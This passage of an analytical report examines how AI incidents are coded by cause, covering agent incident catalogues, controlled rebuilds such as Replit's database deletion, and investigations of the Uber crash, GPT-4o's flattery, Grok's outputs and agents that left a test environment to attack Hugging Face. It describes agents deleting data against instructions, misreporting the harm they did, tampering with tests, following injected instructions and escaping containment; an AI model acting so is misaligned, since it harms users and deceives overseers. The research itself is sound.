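Coders can agree because they make the same errors, and this risk is greatest when both are language models. The models are trained on much of the same text, and researchers usually give them the same report and instructions, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Running one model repeatedly helps even less. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average self-consistency of 94 per cent in the MIT pilot, but a model can misapply a category the same way every time.

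In a direct test by Lambros and Wilson, a human reviewer labelled 1,200 of their incidents before seeing how the three models had voted, and disagreed with the models' consensus on about 75 per cent. After seeing the votes, the reviewer made a final decision and still overruled the consensus on 553 incidents, or 46 per cent. These very high rates do not prove that the models were wrong so often, because many of the categories overlap and there was only one reviewer, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

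The reviewer apparently switched to the models' answer in about 350 cases after seeing it. The models' answer may have corrected an oversight, or the reviewer may simply have accepted a defensible label. The same effect may have occurred in the ROGUE-AI study, where one of the researchers checked the final labels of 30 random incidents and agreed with the root cause in all 30. If people disagreed with these labels as often as GPT-5.6-luna did when it chose its own, agreement on all 30 would be extremely unlikely. It is easier to accept a reasonable label than to choose the same one independently, so a check in which the reviewer can see the answer is weak evidence of accuracy.

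### How coding errors change the counts

Even a fairly accurate coder can badly miscount a rare cause. Let p be the true share of incidents with the cause. *Sensitivity* is the share of those incidents that the coder correctly labels, and *specificity* is the share of all other incidents that the coder correctly leaves unlabelled. The coder finds p × sensitivity of the incidents, and wrongly adds a share of the rest:

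observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If 1 per cent of incidents involve misgeneralization, a coder with a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent will report almost four times the true share. Among 10,000 incidents, 100 involve misgeneralization, and the coder finds 85 of them. The coder also mislabels 3 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 297. The observed share is therefore 382 in 10,000, or 3.8 per cent, and 78 per cent of the flagged incidents are false positives.

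The same coder does much better with a common cause:

| True share | Observed share | Flagged incidents that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 22% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 60% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 76% |
| 40% | 35.8% | 95% |

With these error rates, any cause below about 17 per cent will look more common than it is, and any cause above that will look less common. Changes over time will also look smaller than they are. If the true share doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, the observed share would rise only from 3.8 to 4.6 per cent.

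Agreement statistics would reveal the problem only if the coders' errors were independent. Two such coders would agree on 94 per cent of incidents when the true share is 1 per cent, but their kappa would be about 0.18, a clear warning. If they made exactly the same errors, as two similar language models might, kappa would be 1 and the observed share would still be 3.8 per cent.

In principle, researchers can correct the count by solving the formula for p:

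p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a rare cause, however, the estimated true share depends heavily on the exact specificity. With an observed share of 3.8 per cent, a specificity of 97 per cent gives a true share of 1 per cent, but 96.5 per cent gives 0.4 per cent and 97.5 per cent gives 1.6 per cent. To measure a specificity of about 97 per cent to within half a point, researchers would have to check roughly 4,500 incidents without the cause, more than twice as many incidents as the AIID contains.

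Lambros and Wilson used a more elaborate correction, a statistical model that carries uncertainty about the error rates through to the result. With it, many of their categories could fall anywhere across ten or more places in a ranking of 20, which probably fairly reflects how little the labels establish. Their base classifier never used "out of scope", although about 38 per cent of the reviewed incidents belonged there. When a coder finds none of the true cases in a category (zero sensitivity), no correction can recover their number from the labels.

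Having people read every flagged incident would be more practical for a database the size of the AIID. With 1,828 incidents and the error rates in the example, the coder would flag about 70, about 16 of them correctly. Checking a random sample of the remaining incidents would help show whether the coder was missing many others.

Classification errors can also make a cause look rarer than it is. The MIT tracker placed at most 8 of 988 incidents under AI systems that pursue their own goals, the subdomain that mentions goal misgeneralization. It therefore wrongly included at most 8, so its specificity for this label must be above 99 per cent. But its sensitivity is unknown. If it correctly labelled 8 incidents but found only one in ten of those that belong there, the true share would be about 8 per cent.

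## Agent incidents: catalogues and controlled rebuilds

Someone classifying an incident from a written account cannot find out whether the harm would have happened without the supposed cause. Researchers can now test this for incidents involving AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use, such as a command line, a mailbox or a payment service, and acts on the results. Because agents work mostly with files, messages and accounts, researchers can copy the situation, change one thing and see whether an agent does the same harm again.

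They need a list of incidents first, and two recent lists give very different impressions of how often an attacker is behind the harm.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The compilers of *The Agent Incident Registry* collected 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a source and a quotation that supports it. The records fall into four classes, according to how the event came to light:

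| Class | What it covers | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Attacks or attempted attacks that someone observed | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | Failures with no adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | Weaknesses in released products that somebody reported so that the vendor could fix them | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | Tests that researchers set up | 86 | 3 (3%) |

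The compilers count harm as realized only if a real party suffered it. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The compilers treat this as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. They count it as realized harm that Replit's coding agent deleted SaaStr's database.

Of the records, 184 (38 per cent) involve realized harm, but this share mostly reflects how many vulnerability reports the compilers found. If they had collected twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same low rate of harm, the share would have fallen to about 24 per cent. Nearly half of the 92 failures without an adversary involve physical machines that do not run on generative AI, so this class cannot be used as a count of failures by language-model agents.

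The compilers also had to decide whether the agent itself had acted, and they concluded that it had in 380 records. In most of the others, the AI system was the target of an attack or a person acted on its output. Of the 380, 124 (33 per cent) involved realized harm. But the compilers marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent had acted, 65 of them among the 380 and 48 outside. They then calculated the lowest and highest values the 33 per cent figure could take, depending on how the debatable records were classified.

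They get the lowest figure by removing the 24 debatable records that involve harm and adding the debatable records from outside the collection that do not, which gives 100 harmful records out of roughly 373, or 27 per cent. They get the highest by doing the reverse, which gives roughly 155 out of 370, or 42 per cent. The range from 27 to 42 per cent covers one kind of labelling dispute within this collection and is not a margin of error for how often deployed agents do harm.

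The choice of sources changes the figures about as much. A generative AI system acted in 336 records, and 81 of these (24 per cent) involve realized harm. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involve realized harm. Without that website, the share with realized harm rises to 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40 per cent.

A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement. The compilers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they select and label incidents.

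### Whether demonstrations count

Wang and colleagues compiled the other list for ROGUE-AI, their system for rebuilding incidents. The list covers events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept an incident only if they could verify it, an action the agent chose had caused the harm, and they could reproduce it without training a model. This left 199 incidents.

The most common root cause, with 82 incidents, is "untrusted instruction", in which an agent follows text from a web page, an email or a similar source as if it were an order. Prompt injection attacks exploit this. Of these 82 incidents, 76 are demonstrations by researchers on released products. Most of the incidents that caused harm in the wild had no attacker (62 of 72, out of 199 incidents in total).

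| Incidents counted | Total | With an attacker | Untrusted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible incidents | 199 | 109 (55%) | 82 (41%) |
| All except researchers' demonstrations | 110 | 21 (19%) | 6 (5%) |
| Only those that caused harm in the wild | 72 | 10 (14%) | 2 (3%) |

The share of incidents with an attacker falls from 55 to 14 per cent even though no labels change. Both figures are correct, but the first depends heavily on what researchers choose to attack. The third row is better for questions about harm that has already happened.

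The count of cases in the wild may still understate how common attacks are. The most common harm in those cases was data loss (32 of 72), which an owner soon notices. The demonstrated injections mostly disclosed data (44 of 76), and a victim may never find out about a leak.

The third row also leaves out much malicious use. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, and they counted attack campaigns from threat reports separately, so their 10 incidents are attacks on somebody else's agent. *The Agent Incident Registry* also covers agents that attackers operate themselves. Of its 81 records in which a generative system acted and harm occurred, 44 (54 per cent) come from attacks in the wild and 34 had no adversary. The difference in scope probably explains much of the gap between the two sources, so the finding that 62 of 72 incidents had no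 attacker does not show that malicious use of agents is rare.

Other catalogues have narrower inclusion rules. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) covers 547 safety failures from public bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers concluded that the most consequential failures arose during ordinary tasks, not adversarial misuse. But people file bug reports when a coding tool malfunctions, so this catalogue would rarely include a criminal's successful use of one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists 695 incidents and excludes any in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, which removes the demonstrations that make up so much of the other two lists.

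METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the most selective of the catalogues. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. This criterion excludes nearly all incidents caused by malicious users or faulty instructions, however common they are. METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests and 21 in documents that Anthropic published about its models.

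### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code. The agent then deleted the production database. By SaaStr's own account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

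Lemkin had not expected the development and live versions to share a database. After some queries returned nothing, the agent ran a destructive command on that database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told him recovery was impossible, but that he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, for most applications the agent can read a copy of the live data but cannot change it.

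The shared database and the deletion are therefore well established, but the reason for the agent's decision is not. Much of the public explanation comes from the agent, which said when questioned that it had panicked. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) also relies on the agent's account for the exact command, which changes a database's structure. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* describes the same kind of command. Agents' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, and this agent had already been wrong about recovery. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, the final message from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

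The databases' labels capture little of this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has the MIT tracker's labels "AI", "unintentional", "post-deployment" and "lack of capability or robustness", so a count of labels would miss the shared database. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse", although it describes no misuse. It also calls the data loss permanent.

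Similar deletions have happened since. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted another company's production database and its backups, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The entry attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

### How a rebuild works

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a causal claim: with a certain hazard present, agents cause the harm more often than without it. They break the claim into five parts, which for Replit are:

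- Task: fix a broken search for executives in a demonstration application.
- Environment: a software project under a code freeze.
- Hazard: the project's tests use the production database.
- Action: the agent runs the tests.
- Harm: the production records disappear.

AI agents do most of the work of turning this claim into an experiment:

1. One agent checks the report against the most detailed source it can find, and another ties each part of the claim to a sentence in the sources. If the sources omit something, such as the agent's general instructions, the builder uses a neutral default and may not add pressure or hints.
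2. A builder creates an offline copy with the hazard in place, the *incident condition*. In the Replit copy, the tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases 1,206 records.
3. The builder creates a *matched control*, which differs from the incident condition only in lacking the hazard. In the Replit control, the tests use a temporary database.
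4. Programs and a model from another company check both versions. A script that acts recklessly must cause the harm in the incident condition but not in the control, and a careful script must not cause it in either. The reviewing model checks that somebody doing the task normally would come across the hazard.
5. Models attempt the task several times in each version. After each session, a program inspects the database to see whether the records are still there, and ignores the agent's own account.
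6. The researchers compare the two harm rates.

The quantity they estimate is

effect of the hazard = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without it)

The researchers decide which sessions have the hazard, so the difference between sessions with and without it is not just the result of other factors, such as careless companies choosing both shared databases and worse agents.

With so few sessions, chance can produce a difference, so the researchers use Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the hazard had no effect. If 4 of 15 incident sessions and none of 15 control sessions are harmful, that probability is just under 0.05. The researchers apply a stricter limit because they are testing many rebuilds. They call a claim "supported" if the result passes, and "suggestive" if harm occurred but the result does not pass.

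Harm occurred in about half of the incident sessions in the Replit rebuild, but the rate differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6-luna erased nothing in six sessions or in 60 repeat sessions. The software around a model may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erased the records in one of three sessions in the researchers' own setup, but in none of three in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it stopped to ask permission.

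### Results of 108 rebuilds

The project produced 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of the rebuilds, counting a rebuild if at least one session caused harm.

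The 89 per cent also includes models other than the main five:

| Outcome | Rebuilds |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five main models caused harm in the first runs | 57 (53%) |
| Only older or weaker models caused harm, with the rebuild unchanged | 23 (21%) |
| Harm occurred only after changes to the rebuild | 16 (15%) |
| No model caused harm | 12 (11%) |

Of the 57 rebuilds in the first row, 32 supported the claim statistically, 23 were suggestive and 2 had no usable control. The share of reported failures that recent models still repeat is therefore closer to 53 than to 89 per cent.

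The changes in the third row could only remove something from the rebuild that was not in the report, restore a detail that was, or give the agent more turns. The controls received the same changes, so the comparison remained fair. But revising failed rebuilds makes success more likely overall, because they had several chances to succeed and the successful rebuilds had no corresponding chance to fail.

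Some results are quite stable. The researchers ran 15 of the rebuilds another 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna. Every rebuild in which the model had previously caused harm produced harm again, the others stayed harmless, and the controls produced no harm in 600 sessions. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 per cent of incident sessions on the 63 rebuilds it could complete, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the main five models. The rates are therefore specific to the models tested, and new releases may soon make them out of date.

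Harm rates depend much more on the environment than on which of these five models is used. Differences between rebuilds explain 75 per cent of the variation, while differences between models explain 2 per cent. Root cause explains only 18 per cent, so an incident's root-cause label is a poor guide to how often the harm will recur.

### What a successful rebuild establishes

A rebuild can establish that a hazard leads some recent models to do the reported harm while they carry out an ordinary task, which a coder cannot learn from reading about the incident. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues more generally that someone who labels a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. For example, a shared database and a code freeze were both present when Replit's agent deleted the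 data, and rereading would not show which one mattered.

The harm rate in the controls is near zero largely by design, because the checks reject any control in which a reckless script can cause the harm. The rate in the incident condition is more informative, because it measures how often an agent runs into the hazard without being told to be reckless.

Even if removing one hazard prevents the harm, that hazard is not necessarily the only cause. Replit could also have prevented the deletion by giving the agent no password for the live database or by blocking destructive commands, and either change would probably have produced a harmless control too. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests diagnoses of agent failures by replaying them, similarly acknowledges that an intervention can prevent a failure without removing its earliest cause. The comparison also keeps the code freeze in both versions. An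 agent that runs the tests in the control has made the same decision without doing damage, so the rebuild cannot explain why an agent would go ahead during a freeze.

A rebuild also cannot recover what happened in the original session. In the Replit rebuild, an agent runs tests, whereas the original agent apparently ran a database command after seeing empty results. The substitute is reasonable because both events share the same hazard. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a test without deleting a database.

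Researchers can investigate causes better when they have the original records. The method in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) starts from a recorded run, has the agent choose one step again many times, and measures how the outcomes change. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* recommends restoring the same agent to the same state and changing only the part of its history that supposedly caused the failure. Public reports almost never contain enough information for either method. Of the 12 rebuilds that never produced harm, 7 concern destructive actions or cloud services, and their sources describe the harmful command but little of the session that led to it. For the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues could rebuild only the first step.

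When sources give few details, the builder's guesses can determine the result. A second AI model rebuilt 11 incidents from the catalogue without seeing the first versions. Overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 incident sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old. But the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases, about as often as two coin tosses would match. The sample is small, but it suggests that the overall rates are more reliable than the result for any one incident.

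### Sorting the root causes

After incidents are rebuilt, a coder still has to translate their root-cause labels into the three causes. Language models assigned these labels and agreed with each other moderately well. Attacks are easy to classify, because a coder who asks about intent first will record malicious use if an attacker planted the instructions that an agent followed or supplied a malicious component.

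The other large categories are much harder:

| Root cause | All incidents | In the wild | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 25 | 23 | Misspecification, misgeneralization, deployment failure or "other" |
| Unchecked authority | 27 | 21 | Misspecification or deployment failure |
| Goal overreach | 27 | 10 | Misspecification or misgeneralization |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 7 | Misgeneralization or "other" |

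*Wrong target* means that the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount, as Claude Code did when it removed the live systems of the website DataTalks.Club. The label describes the mistake, which can have any of four causes. If the user's instructions pointed to the wrong target, the cause is misspecification. If they pointed to the right one and the agent failed because the setup was unlike anything in its training, the cause is misgeneralization. An agent that often confuses targets belongs under "other". If a company made two targets hard to tell apart, the incident may be a deployment failure for which the company is responsible.

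*Unchecked authority* is designed for incidents that no other label fits. It covers cases where an agent did roughly what somebody asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have required someone to confirm. In one case, coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts. A coder who thinks the instructions covered such a step will record misspecification. If "allowed" is read more narrowly, to require an instruction that covers the act, deployment failure seems the better label, because the organisation gave the agent power without a limit. Misgeneralization is the least likely of the three causes here, since the agent stayed close to its task.

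*Goal overreach* covers agents that leave the scope of a task, tamper with tests or escape from a restricted environment. This category looks most like the laboratory examples of misgeneralization, but a coder cannot confirm that cause without knowing what training rewarded. If training rewarded an agent for passing tests by any means, the specification favoured tampering with them. Reports on evaluations can contain evidence of both causes. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which some prompts were misconfigured, which suggests faulty instructions. In some runs, however, agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

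*Instruction disregard* at least rules out the user's instructions as the fault, because the agent broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze.

The labels "wrong target", "unchecked authority" and "goal overreach" cover 54 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild. So for three quarters of these incidents, the label doesn't show whether the cause was misspecification or something else.

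The most useful evidence on this question comes from a further experiment, in which Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, stopped each just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again with one thing changed. They counted a change as revealing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of equal length did not. At least one change met this test in 118 sessions, and several did in 62 of those, which further supports recording more than one cause per incident.

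Removing the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it, reduced harm in 63 sessions. This is fairly direct evidence of a fault in the instructions, though it doesn't show what objective the model was trained on. In 53 sessions, telling the agent about the hazard, whether early or late, reduced harm, so the agent had lacked information. In 42 sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful step despite every change, including a warning immediately beforehand. Those sessions are the best candidates for misgeneralization, but the model may be bad at using warnings, or its training may have rewarded finishing tasks regardless of harm.

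In a separate test on rebuilds that had often produced harm, telling agents about the hazard helped more than restating an existing rule. When the rule was restated, harm still occurred in 67 to 80 per cent of sessions. When a note named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62 per cent of sessions for the other models. In most cases the agents had a rule but failed to see that it mattered, which is evidence against missing rules being the usual cause. This does not establish misgeneralization, because the agents may overlook ordinary hazards everywhere, which would be a general weakness rather than a problem with unfamiliar conditions.

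To separate faulty specifications from unexpected generalization, researchers would have to keep the objective fixed and vary the training conditions, as in the grid-game experiment with short and long episodes. Wang and colleagues excluded any incident that they could reproduce only by training a model, so their rebuilds don't allow this comparison. A developer with its own training records could make it.

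## Five incidents whose causes were investigated

Developers and official investigators can consult logs, design documents and training records that coders rarely see. They published some of this evidence after five well-known incidents. This section compares the label a coder would probably have chosen from early news with the label the later evidence supports. The early labels are judgements, reached by asking the three questions in order (intent, specification, unfamiliar conditions), and another coder might choose differently. The incidents are unusual, since companies seldom explain a failure in this much detail unless it has drawn a lot of attention.

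### Uber's fatal test-car crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel of the car, a modified Volvo, to take over in an emergency.

The first reports described a dark road with no crossing and a pedestrian partly hidden behind a bicycle, and nobody appeared to have intended the harm. A coder reading them would probably have recorded misgeneralization, assuming that a car designed to avoid pedestrians had failed to recognise one in unfamiliar conditions.

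The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for 20 months. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman. The system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
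| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other". The system plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second. |
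| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the system starts a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never did so with her. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

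Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally met people crossing mid-road, and their training covered the hazard. Uber knew about the situation but had not designed the software to expect it, so misgeneralization is hard to defend as the cause.

The braking rules were also deliberate, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or too abrupt an increase in braking, the system delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to intervene. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it braked hard only if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gradually, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

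A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests how much these limits mattered. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. The police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate braking at Uber's limit of 0.71 g would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. The real benefit would have been smaller, because brakes take a moment to reach full force and Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase.

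Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not give one system priority over the other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But the British organisation Thatcham Research restaged the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

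The NTSB nonetheless gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up only about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

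They also considered her inattention a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had not taken effective steps against it and did not supervise its operators properly, although it had the tools to do so. The investigators listed these failings as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. Prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the police were still investigating the crash. A coder who relied on that decision would have missed Uber's part in the crash.

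Misspecification best describes the braking rules and the missing allowance for jaywalkers, and deployment failure best describes the poor supervision. If only one label were allowed, a coder following the three questions would choose misspecification, since the car braked exactly as its rules required, while one who copied the board's probable cause would choose deployment failure. Neither label covers the software's difficulty recognising a person with a bicycle, which may have been a general lack of capability.

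Uber later addressed several of these faults. It changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

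A coder could rule out malice from the screenshots but little else, so the safest label would have been "unknown". Someone who assumed OpenAI had trained the model to be honest might have chosen misgeneralization, because the model was evidently not doing what its developer wanted.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals that score a model's answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

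An example with invented numbers shows how adding a useful signal can reverse a model's incentives. Suppose that the total reward is

total = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings

where w is the weight on user ratings.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if w = 0 | Total if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

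The main signal scores the honest answer higher in both cases. But when user ratings have a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer has the higher total score, so training will favour it. If something like this happened to GPT-4o, the cause is misspecification, because the specification ranked the wrong behaviour above the right one.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It suspected that several changes had together caused the flattery, including changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. The mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI did not describe a matched control, such as retraining the model without the user ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared.

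The evidence about the release itself is stronger, partly because it embarrasses OpenAI. The company's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. The trial missed the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, and users liked being flattered. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and launched the update anyway. A coder who can record several causes should add deployment failure.

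### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some users were trying to provoke it. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please.

A coder who accepted Musk's explanation and considered intent first could have recorded the cause as malicious use, as with Microsoft's Tay. But journalists had also noticed that in its public instructions, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as it could substantiate them. A coder who read those articles might have chosen misspecification from the start.

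In a statement on X on 12 July, xAI blamed a software update that had been live for about 16 hours and had exposed Grok to outdated instructions. The company said it had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. Those lines required Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, according to xAI, Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforced the hateful views of users in the same thread.

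On this account, users contributed to the incident but were not its main cause. Their posts supplied much of the hatred, and Grok had instructions to match it. But extremists were presumably posting on X before and after the update, so their presence alone does not explain why Grok's behaviour changed so sharply that day. Misspecification is therefore the better single label. A coder could add malicious use for any exchange in which a user deliberately baited Grok into a hateful reply.

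xAI also stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of the software change, but it does not show that the model played no part in the harm. None of the lines that xAI identified mentions Jews or Hitler. Another model with the same instructions might have been rude about politicians and still refused to praise Hitler, and xAI did not publish a comparison that would settle this. The misspecification label is most secure for replies that copied a hateful thread, since the instruction to reflect a post's tone covers them in its ordinary meaning. It is less secure for hateful replies to ordinary posts.

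Finally, xAI had released an update that restored instructions it no longer meant to use. This was a deployment failure, and better checks before release might have prevented it even without rewriting the old instructions.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit images on the site with Grok. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it often complied. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

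Musk first responded by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. News reports described users who deliberately humiliated real people, so a coder would have recorded the cause as malicious use. Some users may have considered the pictures a joke, but they chose the victims and asked for the images.

Later evidence does not overturn that label, but it also concerns the company's decisions. On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying users. British and EU regulators opened investigations into X, which put the company's conduct in question as well as its users'.

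xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. If that policy counts as the specification, Grok broke it. But the policy is mainly a rule for users, and xAI had released a system that carried out many of the requests it prohibited. xAI had also offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content in its image generator since the previous summer, so it could hardly have been surprised that people would ask for such pictures. It seems more accurate to say that the rules built into the product allowed the behaviour, which makes misspecification a second cause.

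A developer is not a main cause of every crime it could have filtered out. The man who forged documents with ChatGPT for a fake takeover bid misused a general writing tool, and blocking forgery without blocking ordinary letters is hard. Grok's developer, by contrast, added a tool for altering other people's photographs to a site full of strangers' photographs, and the company could restrict a recognisable kind of request. Its decision therefore deserves its own label, though a coder who must choose one cause and asks about intent first will still record malicious use.

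Despite the restrictions, Reuters reporters obtained sexualised images of real people in February. Once the specification clearly bans such images, a coder would have to consider misgeneralization or plain unreliability as the cause, instead of a faulty specification. Two identical pictures can therefore need different labels if users made one before the rule changed and the other after.

### The attack on Hugging Face

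Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that somebody had broken into part of its production systems and reached internal data and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack, from start to finish, to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open one. It reported the incident to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

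Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been measuring its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on the test, although no person had told them to. Before this disclosure, someone coding the incident by cause would readily have recorded it as malicious use.

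Two longer accounts followed in August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three examined the agents’ messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

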